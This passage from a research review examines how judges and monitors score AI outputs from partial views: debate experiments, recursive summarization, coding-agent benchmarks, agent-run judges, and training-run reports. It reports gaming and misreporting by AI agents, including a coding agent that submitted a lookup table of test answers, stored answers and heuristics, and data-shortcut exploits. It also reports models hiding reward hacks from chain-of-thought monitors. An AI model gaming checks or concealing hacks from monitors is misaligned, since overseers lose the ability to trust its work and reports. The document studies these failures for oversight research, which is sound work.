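The adviser helped model judges only a little. GPT-4-Turbo chose the right answer 48% of the time without an adviser and 54% of the time with one. People improved more, from 60% to 78%.

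Khan and colleagues then optimized the adviser, also a language model, with best-of-n selection for n up to 32. The model that picked the most persuasive argument had not seen the story either. As the adviser became more persuasive, the judge became less accurate. Advisers arguing for the wrong answer gained more from selection than those arguing for the right one. Khan and colleagues suspect that earlier training had already made the models good at defending true answers and bad at defending false ones, so they had more room to improve at defending false ones.

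Michael and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced GPT-4 with human advisers, many of them from a university debating team. Judges' accuracy fell from 80% to 74%. GPT-4 was so bad at defending wrong answers that judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Human advisers who defended the wrong answer convinced judges 40% of the time.

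Judges could ask for contrary evidence but often didn't get it. An honest adviser has none to show and a dishonest one withholds it, so the judge sees none in either case. Lang and colleagues' judge faced this problem with a log that showed no errors.

### A rival who picks too

In a *debate*, two advisers who have read the story defend opposite answers. Khan and colleagues gave each debater half as many words per round as they gave a single adviser, so that the judge read about the same amount either way.

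| Judge in Khan and colleagues' study | No help | Single adviser | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (from another study) |

Michael and colleagues found that, with human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time with a single adviser. Judges in debates also saw less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%. A dishonest debater can still leave out the damaging passage, but the opponent has a strong incentive to quote it.

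In debates, by contrast, judges became more accurate as optimization made the debaters more persuasive, because the honest side gained more. Khan and colleagues selected among finished arguments and did not train the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training the debaters also made judges more accurate.

Both research teams read the human judges' mistakes and recorded the causes. Their records roughly separate mistakes caused by missing evidence from those caused by misjudged evidence, though one mistake can have several causes. Wen and colleagues' data lack this breakdown.

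| Cause of the mistake | Khan, single adviser | Khan, debate | Michael, single adviser | Michael, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | 74% | – | 52% | – |
| Honest side failed to show its best evidence | 13% | 67% | 20% | 46% |
| Judge overlooked or misread something shown | 11% | 25% | 20% | 38% |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 3% | 5% | 24% | 29% |

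Missing evidence is the most common cause in all four columns. In debates, though, the fault lies with an honest debater who fails to find a passage rather than a liar who withholds it, and better debaters should miss passages less often. Khan and colleagues classified 161 mistakes. Michael and colleagues' percentages are consistent with about 25 mistakes in each condition, so the differences between their columns could easily be due to chance.

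Misreading still causes some of the judge's errors. When Khan and colleagues removed the advisers' prose and left only quotations, the model judge became more accurate, both with one adviser and in debates. It was least accurate when the arguments contained no quotations. The prose apparently helped the dishonest side more than it helped the judge, though the advisers may also have quoted more when they could do nothing else.

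A majority vote of three GPT-4-Turbo judgments removed 19% of the errors in debates but slightly lowered accuracy with a single adviser. Voting doesn't show the judge any passage that the adviser has withheld.

### The same contest with pixels

Text debates mix the choice of evidence with skill at arguing. The digit experiment in *AI safety via debate* removes the arguing and keeps the judge and the amount of evidence fixed:

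1. The researchers train a neural network to name handwritten digits from six pixels, picked at random from those with ink on them. They then freeze it as the judge.
2. Two players see a new digit, which the judge does not. One player has to defend the true digit and the other a false one, named in advance.
3. The players take turns revealing one inked pixel each until the judge has six. Before each move, a player simulates 10,000 continuations and uses the frozen judge to see which ones win.
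4. The judge scores the two digits on the revealed pixels, and the one with the higher score wins.
5. The players repeat the game for all nine false digits. The honest player gets credit for the image only by beating every one of them.

In a harder version for the honest player, the liar names no digit and wins if the judge picks any wrong one.

| Pixels shown | Picked at random | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar names a digit |
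|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge did far better with four pixels from a debate in which the liar had to name a digit than with six random pixels, though part of this gain comes from the judge comparing only two digits. When the liar didn't have to name a digit and moved last, the honest player won only 51.0% of the four-pixel games, barely above the judge's accuracy with random pixels.

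The experiment never has one player pick all the pixels, so it doesn't measure the judge's accuracy with a lone adviser. In principle, that accuracy would depend entirely on what the player wanted. An honest player could do at least as well alone as in a debate, since it could pick any set of pixels that a debate would produce, but a liar could pick whichever set the judge misreads.

Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5, for example, easily passed for an 8. This is probably because players can reveal only inked pixels, so the honest player can't point to the blank paper where an 8 would have ink. Quotations have the same limitation, because they can't show that something is absent from a story.

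### Letting a rival find the error

In theory, debate spares the judge a long search because a rival points out the errors. *AI safety via debate* gives the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice gives the wrong total for the primes among the first million numbers. She must also give a total for each half of the range. If the two don't add up to her first figure, the judge sees it at once. If they do, at least one of them is wrong, and her rival, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

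The judge has done some addition and one check. Checking one number at random would have had a one-in-a-million chance of finding a single error. The paper proves that with perfect players, a judge who can only do quick computations can settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that includes perfect play in many board games.

The method requires every wrong claim to contain a smaller wrong claim, and Bob to know where it is. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes how this can fail. In debates that Barnes and Christiano studied in 2020, the dishonest side sometimes made an *obfuscated argument*, one so long and complicated that the honest side couldn't give a short rebuttal. The judge may read every step of such an argument and still be unable to tell who is right.

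### When nothing is hidden

If debate works by bringing hidden text to the judge's attention, it should help less when there is no hidden text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine tasks of 128 questions each. In three tasks, the advisers had an article that the judge couldn't read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, judges and advisers had the same material, and most of the judges were weaker models than the advisers.

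Debate gave more accurate judgments than a single adviser in both groups. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a single adviser is easy to improve on, because it defends the wrong answer half the time. Compared with a judge who had no help, the results differed between the groups, as expected. With a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, a 7-billion-parameter model called Gemma. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, it helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made both Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the debater, so as a judge it had no stronger model to learn from. On the image task, debate made no clear difference.

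Failed debates suggest why. In 11 of 12 failures on a logic task, the judge had the information it needed but made a reasoning error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. An extra debater can show the judge more evidence but can't make it reason better about that evidence.

On tasks where the article is normally hidden from the judge, every judge was most accurate when it could read the article. Longer debates didn't help, nor did choosing the best of four arguments. Khan and colleagues likewise found that letting human judges question the debaters had no benefit.

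Debate has failed in other settings too. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater, they found no real difference in judges' accuracy between debate (78%) and a single adviser (80%). GPT-4 repeated its own quotations and rarely answered its opponent's points. Kenton and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people debated QuALITY questions for one or two turns, with no significant benefit to the judges. Those judges could read the story for a short time, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators could, so it is far from clear that a short debate would have protected the evaluators.

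The experiments with models used GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and their contemporaries as debaters and advisers, and these are much weaker than current systems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, still cites the studies by Michael, Khan, Kenton and their colleagues for the comparison between debate and a single adviser. If the trend Khan and colleagues found continues, stronger models should make a single adviser more dangerous and debate more useful, but these studies can't show how far the trend extends.

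### An adviser who picks the answer

Few real systems defend a wrong answer half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have given anyway. Those answers were right 88% of the time on tasks with a hidden article, 84% on other text tasks and 71% on the image task.

A judge who always agreed with such an adviser would be right 88% of the time on the first kind of task without checking anything. The actual judges came close to this. The adviser convinced them about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. Rewards based on their judgments would therefore reinforce the adviser's mistakes along with its correct answers, even though the judges' overall accuracy looks good.

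With an opponent present, judges caught many more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. On the tasks with a hidden article, overall accuracy was lower with an opponent than with a single adviser. The debate judge may still be better for training, because its score depends more on whether the answer is right.

### Summaries of summaries

When a judge reads only a summary, the system being judged chooses everything the judge reads. Checking a book's summary against the book takes many hours. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) avoided this by splitting the task. Their model summarized short sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. Raters compared each summary only with the text directly below it, so the person who rated the final version didn't need to read the book.

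When a lowest-level summary omits a fact, only the rater at that level can see the omission. Suppose there are three levels, and each drops 10% of the important facts it receives. The final summary then contains about 73% of the important facts in the book, but its rater sees only that it covers 90% of the important facts in its source. Raters at higher levels can't detect invented facts from lower levels either. If a section summary includes a marriage between the wrong characters, the raters above it will treat the marriage as part of the source.

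Careful raters would catch many such errors where they first occur, but they can't catch all of them. In a detective novel, a gardener might wear gloves on a hot day in chapter 3, and the last chapter might reveal that the gloves hid a burn. Someone who summarizes chapter 3 alone can sensibly leave the gloves out, and the rater of that summary is right to accept it. The rater of the whole-book summary then reads a solution without its main clue. This can happen even when someone has read every page and nobody has misread anything, because only a reader of both chapters can notice that the gloves matter.

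Wu and colleagues separately tested the finished model with people who had read the whole book. These readers rated about 5% of the model's summaries as highly as human-written summaries.

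## Code, agent runs, web pages and video scored from a partial record

Software is easier to check than a book summary, because a program can run extra tests on code, replay an agent's actions or press every button on a web page. Researchers can therefore score the same output twice, once from the partial record that a judge usually gets and once from a fuller one. The difference between the scores has to be interpreted according to whether anyone optimized against the partial one. In the code studies below, agents repeatedly revised their work to raise a visible score, but nobody trained the underlying models on it. In the studies of agent runs, researchers only measured judges, while in those of web pages and video, they trained generators on the scores.

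### Features that work only separately

A test suite is a view of a program, since it shows only what the program does on a few chosen inputs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The smallest was a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) and the largest an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each task came with a written specification and visible tests that check one feature at a time. The held-back tests combine features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-back test may ask for all three in one query. The measure is

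gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-back tests passed.

The reference solutions pass both suites, so a gap of zero is possible.

Agents got close to full marks on the visible tests almost everywhere, but their scores on the held-back tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a gap of 43 to 48 points between the two under each of three search strategies. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so models released since then may do better on these tasks. Gaps also tended to grow with program size, though the relationship is loose (R² = 0.21). The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, and the worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines but 100 points for tasks over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues suggest that connections between features multiply faster than tests of single features. Wang and Huang made the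 same argument about pairs of tools.

One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-back ones. It had separate routines for joining and grouping, and the grouping routine couldn't find columns that came from a join. This is an unseen relation, because the visible tests checked every feature but not the information the features needed to share.

In a second case, OpenAI's agent Codex cheated outright on a task to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and submitted a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-back ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-back ones. The search program selected the lookup table because it ranked candidates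 by their visible score, much as best-of-n selection would. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that features failing to work together were far more common.

SpecBench calls the whole gap reward hacking, which is too strong a claim. Tests that combine features are harder, so a genuine but unfinished program will usually have a gap too, and the genuine compiler had one of 10 points. SpecBench has no comparison group of agents that worked from the specification alone, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from optimizing against the visible tests.

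In SpecBench, more search didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often widened. An earlier study by the same team found a clearer trend. Agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics chips, and the visible score was each program's own speed. The researchers then timed the full training of a model that used those programs. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps of optimization and by 57.8 points after 100. Some of this difference may not come from exploiting the score, because a program can get faster and still account for too little of the total running time to matter.

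### Adding tests, and inputs that nobody tried

Zhao and colleagues added visible tests for combinations of features that the original visible tests had omitted, with mixed results. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, although that task has only 11 held-back tests, each worth about 9 points. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and changed little on several others. Zhao and colleagues conclude that extra tests help when the agent could build the right thing but had no reason to, but not when the combination is too hard for it.

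Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler under human supervision, and it passed all of the more than 900 C programs in the standard collection its developers used for testing. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-back ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The standard collection checks only that valid programs run correctly, so it didn't test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

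The 14.5-point gap probably understates the problem. Of the 299 held-back tests, 150 came from the standard collection, so they weren't held back from this compiler. If it passed all 150, it passed only about 66% of the other 149.

### Using held-back tests to detect cheating

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) examined whether held-back tests can identify cheating in individual programs. The researchers gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, along with some of the tests and the script that runs them. The agents could read and edit these files. The researchers held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to 10, and people reviewed the solutions that automatic methods had flagged.

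For nine of the problems, the official tests were faulty or rejected some correct answers. On the other 145, three commercial agents together produced nine solutions that passed all the visible tests but failed a held-back test. Four of these were honest attempts that failed a single test, for instance because the program was too slow or missed an unusual case. Two contained stored answers to the visible tests. The other three relied on heuristics, such as always answering 0 for large inputs because 0 is usually right.

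Three more heuristic solutions, all from Claude Code, passed every test. The held-back tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps. Held-back tests like these detect memorized answers, but SpecBench's can detect more because they exercise the program differently.

Some of Claude Code's attempts to store answers failed even the visible tests, so comparing pass rates would not have found them. GPT-5 did better by reading the code. On the 145 problems, it flagged one honest solution by mistake and missed no known case of cheating. It may have missed others, because people reviewed only 27 solutions closely and spot-checked some of the rest.

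In Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), *BAITBENCH*, the opportunity to cheat lies in the data. One task is to predict a number y from 50 measurements x, where the records come in groups, such as several readings from the same device:

y = β·x + b + noise.

The offset b is the same for all readings from one device and is unrelated to x. The same devices appear in the training data and the public test data, so an agent can look up each device's average and get an excellent public score. The lookup is useless on a hidden test set with new devices. In a second task, the public test data contains near-copies of training records. In a third, the labels are coin flips, so no method can be expected to beat 50% without cheating.

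Seven agents worked to improve the public score. Two model judges labelled 57.1% of the runs as cheating, with rates of 82.5%, 72.5% and 16.3% for the three tasks. The judges saw the agent's code, activity, written summary and both test scores all at once, so these rates don't show which evidence revealed the cheating. The scores alone separate the runs well. On the two tasks that required predicting a number, the typical error was higher on the hidden data by a median of 1.005 in runs labelled as cheating and 0.012 in the others. But the judges had seen those scores, so Prasad and colleagues treat this only as a check that the labels make sense. The size of the difference is more informative than its direction, because 72.4% of the runs not labelled as cheating also did worse on the hidden data.

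For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the runs that both judges labelled as cheating had signs in the agent's own records that it had recognized the shortcut or doubted the method.

Whether "cheating" is the right word depends on the instructions. In half the runs, the prompt asked only for a better public score, and a device's past average is a sensible predictor if the same devices will appear again. The other half can't be excused this way because the prompt warned against such shortcuts, yet the rate was only slightly lower (54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning).

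### Faults that never reach the reply

An agent that handles customer requests may skip a required check and still send the right reply. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how well model judges detect such faults, but did not optimize anything against them.

The setting is a simulated support desk. The agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check eligibility, then refund or escalate the case and reply. A fixed script does all this correctly. Another program takes a correct run, changes one step and replays it, so every later response still comes from the simulated desk. Mohammadi used 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, with 50 for each of six faults. Four of the faults leave the reply exactly as it was:

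- The agent looks up the order again instead of reading the policy.
- It looks up the policy for an invented product.
- It issues a refund without checking eligibility.
- It refunds the wrong amount.

In the other two, the agent stops early with a holding message or adds an invented promise to the reply.

The first judge, a version of the language model Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, read only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each of the four faults that leave the reply unchanged. This looks like partial success, but the judge received exactly the same text for each faulty run as for the correct run behind it, and it flagged the correct runs just as often. Mohammadi's measure of real detection is *paired discrimination*:

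Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their matching correct runs flagged.

Δ was zero for all four faults. This follows from the rule that equal views get equal scores, so using a better model would not change it. The exact flag rates mean little. The judge flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but none of 50 correct escalations of certain kinds, so faults that can occur only in a refund seemed easier to detect. When Mohammadi reran the judge with newer software, the flag rates for the four faults dropped to between 20% and 26%, but Δ stayed at zero.

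The second judge was the same model, but it received every step and had instructions to check each one.

| Runs | Reply-only judge: flagged | Reply-only judge: Δ | Step judge: flagged | Step judge: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply unchanged, right final outcome (125) | 43% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Reply unchanged, wrong final outcome (75) | 73% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Agent stops early (50) | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
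| Invented promise in the reply (50) | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |
| Correct runs (100) | 33% | – | 0% | – |

The step judge caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. With only 100 correct runs tested, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, about 40% of its flags would be wrong.

The judge missed invented promises in 41 of 50 runs. This is a misread view, because the judge had everything it needed to catch them. In one run, the reply said that the agent had also cancelled a subscription linked to the order, but no earlier step mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found them in order and passed the run with 92% confidence. In 11 of the 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. It caught one of the four invented sentences, an apology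 with a voucher, in all 8 runs that included it, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Taking a majority vote of three judgments didn't help, because the judgments mostly missed the same promises.

Flag rates can be misleading. Given the full runs, a smaller model with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of the 400, so it caught 99% of the faults even though its Δ was about zero.

### What the judge is asked to do

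The two main judges differed in both their instructions and what they could see. Mohammadi separated the two effects by testing every combination of instructions and view on the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged. The table gives Δ.

| | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check every step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the request and reply | 0 | about 0 |
| Sees every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

No instruction helped a judge that couldn't see the agent's steps. A judge that saw them but was told to assess only the reply still caught all 100 improper refunds. It caught 32 of the 50 lookups of invented products but only 6 of the 50 runs where the agent looked up the order twice instead of reading the policy.

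The advantage of the fuller record depends on which faults agents actually commit. Mohammadi also had the 14-billion-parameter model run the support desk 60 times. An automatic rule checker found faults in 13 runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these and 18 of the other 47, while the step judge flagged 6 and 4. The share of faulty runs flagged exceeded the share of other runs flagged by about 46 percentage points for the reply-only judge and 38 for the step judge, so seeing the steps brought no clear benefit. This is weak evidence, because there were only 13 faulty runs and the rule checker can't detect two of the six faults. But stopping early shows in the reply, and the step judge passed seven runs that had ended too soon with an answer that sounded final.

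If an agent were trained on scores from the judge that sees only the reply, it would get no extra reward for keeping the eligibility check, and even a small penalty for extra steps would favour skipping it.

### The log and the world it describes

A complete log of an agent's actions can still leave out the harm they cause. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent that emails a presentation to a group, as requested. The log looks routine, but the group includes an address outside the company, which someone would find only by looking up the members.

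The judges were the same model with the same definition of harm, but they could inspect different evidence. One read the log and the agent's final message. Another couldn't see the log but could use read-only tools to examine the files, settings and other data that the agent left behind. The table shows how many confirmed harms each judge caught, and how many at least one of them caught. As in Mohammadi's study, nobody optimized an agent against these judges.

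| Setting | Confirmed harms | Log judge | World judge | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and command line | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% |
| Web browser | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% |
| Desktop tasks | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% |

Each record lacks some information found in the other. The log judge missed a run in which the agent saved a decoy payment card in place of the user's, because the log showed only that it had saved a card. The world judge missed cases where the harm was obeying a malicious instruction and doing so left no trace. The desktop results probably favour the log judge, because people had labelled those harms by reading the logs. Flagging a run whenever either judge does would raise at least 14 false alarms on the 86 harmless desktop runs, since the log judge raised 6 and the world judge 14.

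Setia and colleagues also tried giving a single judge both records, but this worked less well than two separate verdicts. The judge with both records missed more harms than the judge that could examine only the world. On the desktop tasks it made about half as many tool calls (12.6 per run instead of 24.1), perhaps because the log already seemed sufficient for a verdict.

The log judge may also be easier to mislead. In a small test where the agent's actions stayed the same, the log judge caught the harm in 4 of 6 runs, but in only 1 of 6 when the agent's instructions described the action as authorized. That drop could be chance. The world judge caught the harm in all 6 runs under both conditions. Having the agent write more about its own work made no clear difference.

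### Web pages that look good in a screenshot

A screenshot doesn't show whether a button works. *CogEvol* (2026), a report by a company of the same name and Tsinghua University, describes how a team trained models to generate slides and interactive teaching pages, including simulations and games. At first, the reward came only from vision-language models that rated screenshots for appearance, content and layout on different screen sizes. In one training run, the team raised the share of games to a third of the training batch, and the games then got worse by 12.1 points out of 100.

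The team added a program that operates each page's controls in a browser and records what changes. Pages with hard failures, such as unresponsive controls, now scored zero. Retraining the 4-billion-parameter model with this new reward, from the same starting point and on the same data and schedule, raised the game score by 5.8 points. A 27-billion-parameter model shows the contrast in more detail. All the scores below come from the new reward.

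| Type of page | Before this training | Trained on screenshots | Trained with the click test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 54.6 | 18.8 | 57.6 |
| Simulations | 62.8 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Diagrams | 62.1 | 66.0 | 64.4 |
| Code exercises | 50.7 | 59.1 | 53.6 |
| 3D pages | 58.8 | 57.6 | 64.8 |
| Learning pages | 60.5 | 67.2 | 66.1 |

The screenshot reward did about as well as the new one on most pages and better on code exercises, but games fell to a third of their starting score. The CogEvol report attributes this to the screenshot reward measuring nothing that makes a game playable. That explains why games didn't improve, but not why they got worse. With exact optimization and a reference penalty, pages that look the same should work as often as they did before training, so one of the exceptions to that rule must apply. The most impressive opening screens may come from elaborate games that tend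 to break, or training may have changed parameters that affect both looks and function. The report doesn't test these explanations. It also mentions that the screenshot judge's scores for the same games dropped by 9.7 points. Plain exploitation of that judge should have raised its scores, so something else probably contributed.

The model trained on screenshots scored 18.8 on the click test, which is good evidence of a failure because the test wasn't used in its training. The other model's 57.6 is weaker evidence of a fix, since that model was trained on the test. In hand tests, people found 6 of 24 pages unusable in the first round, which used an earlier build, and 3 of 30 in the second, which used the final model. All eight games in the second round were playable. The prompts differed between rounds, and the drop in unusable pages could be chance. On an outside benchmark of computer-science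 explainers, the screenshot-trained model scored 57.96 and the other 57.50, though the model trained on the click test produced more pages without browser errors (123 of 127, compared with 116).

A comparison with human ratings would hardly have revealed the missing click test. On 128 pages, the visual and content ratings alone had a rank correlation of 0.741 with a human rater's scores, and adding the click test and the screen-size checks raised it only to 0.749. The rater even gave some credit to 13 of the 18 pages that the new reward set to zero. Leaving out a check that makes little difference in a sample like this one can still matter a great deal once training rewards outputs that would have failed it.

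### Rewards that run the page

Two other systems trained with rewards that operate the page, though neither study includes a version trained on screenshots alone. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoder*, trained an agent that builds web applications over many steps. A separate program builds and opens the finished application and checks it against a weighted list of requirements. The reward is

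R = G · Q,

where Q is the weighted share of requirements met, and G is 1 if the application runs and displays properly and 0 otherwise.

On a benchmark of 40 tasks by the same team, the interaction score rose from 79.8 to 90.8 with training. On another benchmark, Vision2Web, the average of the visual and functional scores rose from 41.1 to 62.4. Undelivered projects score zero on Vision2Web, and the share delivered rose from 48.5% to 80.3%. Dividing the average scores by these shares gives about 85 per delivered project before training and 78 after. The whole gain on Vision2Web therefore comes from delivering more projects, probably including harder ones.

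WebCoder also limits the harm from using a partial view. It estimates progress during a run by checking how much of the required content appears on the last page the agent opened. This rough estimate only divides credit among the stages of the run, and the adjustments across stages cancel out. The final check of the working application sets the overall level of credit, so inflating the estimate can't make a bad run score well overall.

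*WebVibe* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives half the reward for visual similarity to a reference site and half for passing checks in which a program clicks through the pages. For example, a product filter passes only if the right items appear and the others disappear, so a button that only changes its own colour fails. Pages that don't display get zero.

The next experiment tested what further feedback helped during training. Besides the reward, a copy of the model received information about the first failed click and used it to suggest corrections to the code. The table shows results for the 9-billion-parameter model after 100 steps.

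| Feedback in addition to the reward | Function score, Vision2Web | Overall score, WebVibe's own benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 71.6 |
| Text log | 46.7 | 71.6 |
| Text log and a screenshot after the click | 49.7 | 71.2 |
| Text log and reference and generated pages before and after the click | 50.5 | 73.7 |

Screenshots from before and after a click can show whether the click changed anything, which a single screenshot taken afterward can't. The pairs beat the single screenshot by only 0.8 and 2.5 points, and they also included pictures of the reference page. All four versions used the same click-based reward, which may have left little for the pictures to add.

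### Video judged one frame at a time

A judge that scores video frames separately can't measure motion directly, because motion exists only between frames. *Reward-Forcing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a video generator with ImageReward, the still-image preference model from the text-to-3D tests. When ImageReward scored randomly chosen frames, measured motion dropped by more than 10 percentage points. Scoring only the last frame preserved motion better.

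Scoring more frames made the result worse here. If any frame may be scored, optimization pushes every frame toward the kind of picture that ImageReward rates highest, and a video that repeats one such picture scores very well. Similarly, score distillation pushes each camera's view of a dog toward showing a face. Scoring only the last frame leaves the earlier frames freer to differ from it.

Zhang and colleagues likewise believe the cause is that ImageReward can't measure continuity between frames, but they don't test this or give detailed figures for the comparison. They suggest that the last frame's position at the end of the generation process may also matter. They also saw motion decline as the model learned to imitate a teacher model, so a frame-based reward isn't the only possible cause of still videos.

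The alternative is to reward the clip as a whole. *EgoForge* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for first-person videos of tasks such as opening a fridge and pouring milk. Its reward combines scores for reaching the goal, keeping the scene stable, showing events in a plausible order and looking good. A frozen picture could do well on stability and looks but should do badly on reaching the goal. EgoForge's motion error, measured against real videos, was 2.83, compared with 5.78 for its base model. That comparison covers the whole system, including other training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

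A judge that receives the whole clip may still fail to reward motion. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the frozen judge received whole clips, and motion still collapsed. A developer can check for this before training by applying Mohammadi's paired comparison to video, which means taking a good video, repeating one of its frames for the full length and scoring both versions. If the still version scores as high as the moving one, the reward doesn't measure motion.

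## Reports from training runs

Developers sometimes come across failures while training models for other purposes, and outside testers find more before a model's release. Most reported failures have several possible explanations, because a training run changes many things at once. The reports also seldom show how common a failure is, because companies choose which runs to describe. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, notes that discussion of why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning still relies mostly on qualitative arguments. It proposes a way to measure which training pressures are responsible.

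### A penalty on what the model writes

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act or answer. This text gives a judge a view of how the model reached its output, but the model itself composes that view. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Between its beginning and end:

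- Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%.
- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

If the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the signs of hacking, most of the 61% drop must come from the model using fewer or milder words, not from fewer openly mentioned hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end. Silent hacks would rise from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would fall only from 89 to 80, or by about 10%.

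A calculation shows why such a penalty can change the reasoning without changing the behaviour. Suppose a shortcut adds G to the task score, F is the penalty for mentioning it, and s is the average loss from not planning it in writing.

| What the model does | Gain over an honest attempt | G = 5, F = 10, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | G − F | −5 |
| Takes the shortcut silently | G − s | 4 |
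| Makes an honest attempt | 0 | 0 |

Raising the penalty F to 100 makes no difference to the silent shortcut. The penalty makes honesty the best choice only if s is greater than G, meaning that the shortcut has no net benefit unless the model plans it in writing. A model can change its written reasoning just by leaving out a sentence, whereas the robot hand had to move to change what the camera showed.

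Cheng also points to a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Gemini models generally score higher than OpenAI's, which suggests that s may be small for Gemini models. However, following an instruction about one's reasoning may be a different skill from learning during training to leave something out.

Ordinary drift is a less likely explanation, because although reasoning might get shorter during training, or a practised shortcut might need less planning, both should also have happened in the comparison run. Measurement error is harder to rule out. If the model began to write "simplify the check" instead of "hack the test", the count of hacking terms would fall even though the reasoning was just as open. A classifier that missed the new wording would also count some openly discussed hacks as silent. A single pair of runs also can't show how large the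 effect would be in other models. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

### Silence without a penalty

Reasoning can also fail to reveal a hack even when training doesn't penalize the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open-weight models on three tasks, using rewards that depended only on the output and either matched the instructions or contradicted them. For example, the prompt might set a word limit while the contradictory reward gave credit only to answers that exceeded it.

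Models trained on the wrong rewards ended up hacking in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for the others. Another language model checked for hacking using the instructions and the reasoning but not the output, and it flagged only 18% of the hacking attempts. On the word-limit task, some answers were three times the limit, although the reasoning was mainly about staying within it.

One possible reason is that exact optimization under a reference penalty doesn't change how often each kind of unscored reasoning precedes a given output. A model that exceeds a word limit by accident has usually been trying to keep to it, so rewarding long answers makes both those answers and that kind of reasoning more common. This explanation is tentative because Yan and Hewitt's training objective had no reference penalty.

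The researchers attribute this to models reasoning mostly about what is in the prompt. To test a remedy, they had a language model study scored attempts and describe what seemed to be rewarded, then added this description to the prompt during training. Two measures of how well the reasoning revealed hacking rose by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points, respectively. The method can be used without knowing the hack in advance.

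Some of the missed hacks would be easy to catch from the output. A program that counts words would find every overlong answer, so on that task the monitor failed because it didn't see the relevant part. The coding task is less clear-cut, because a hack there was a program that passed some tests and failed others, which can also happen by mistake. Models trained on the correct reward produced such programs in 11% to 15% of attempts.

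### Guessing what the grader checks

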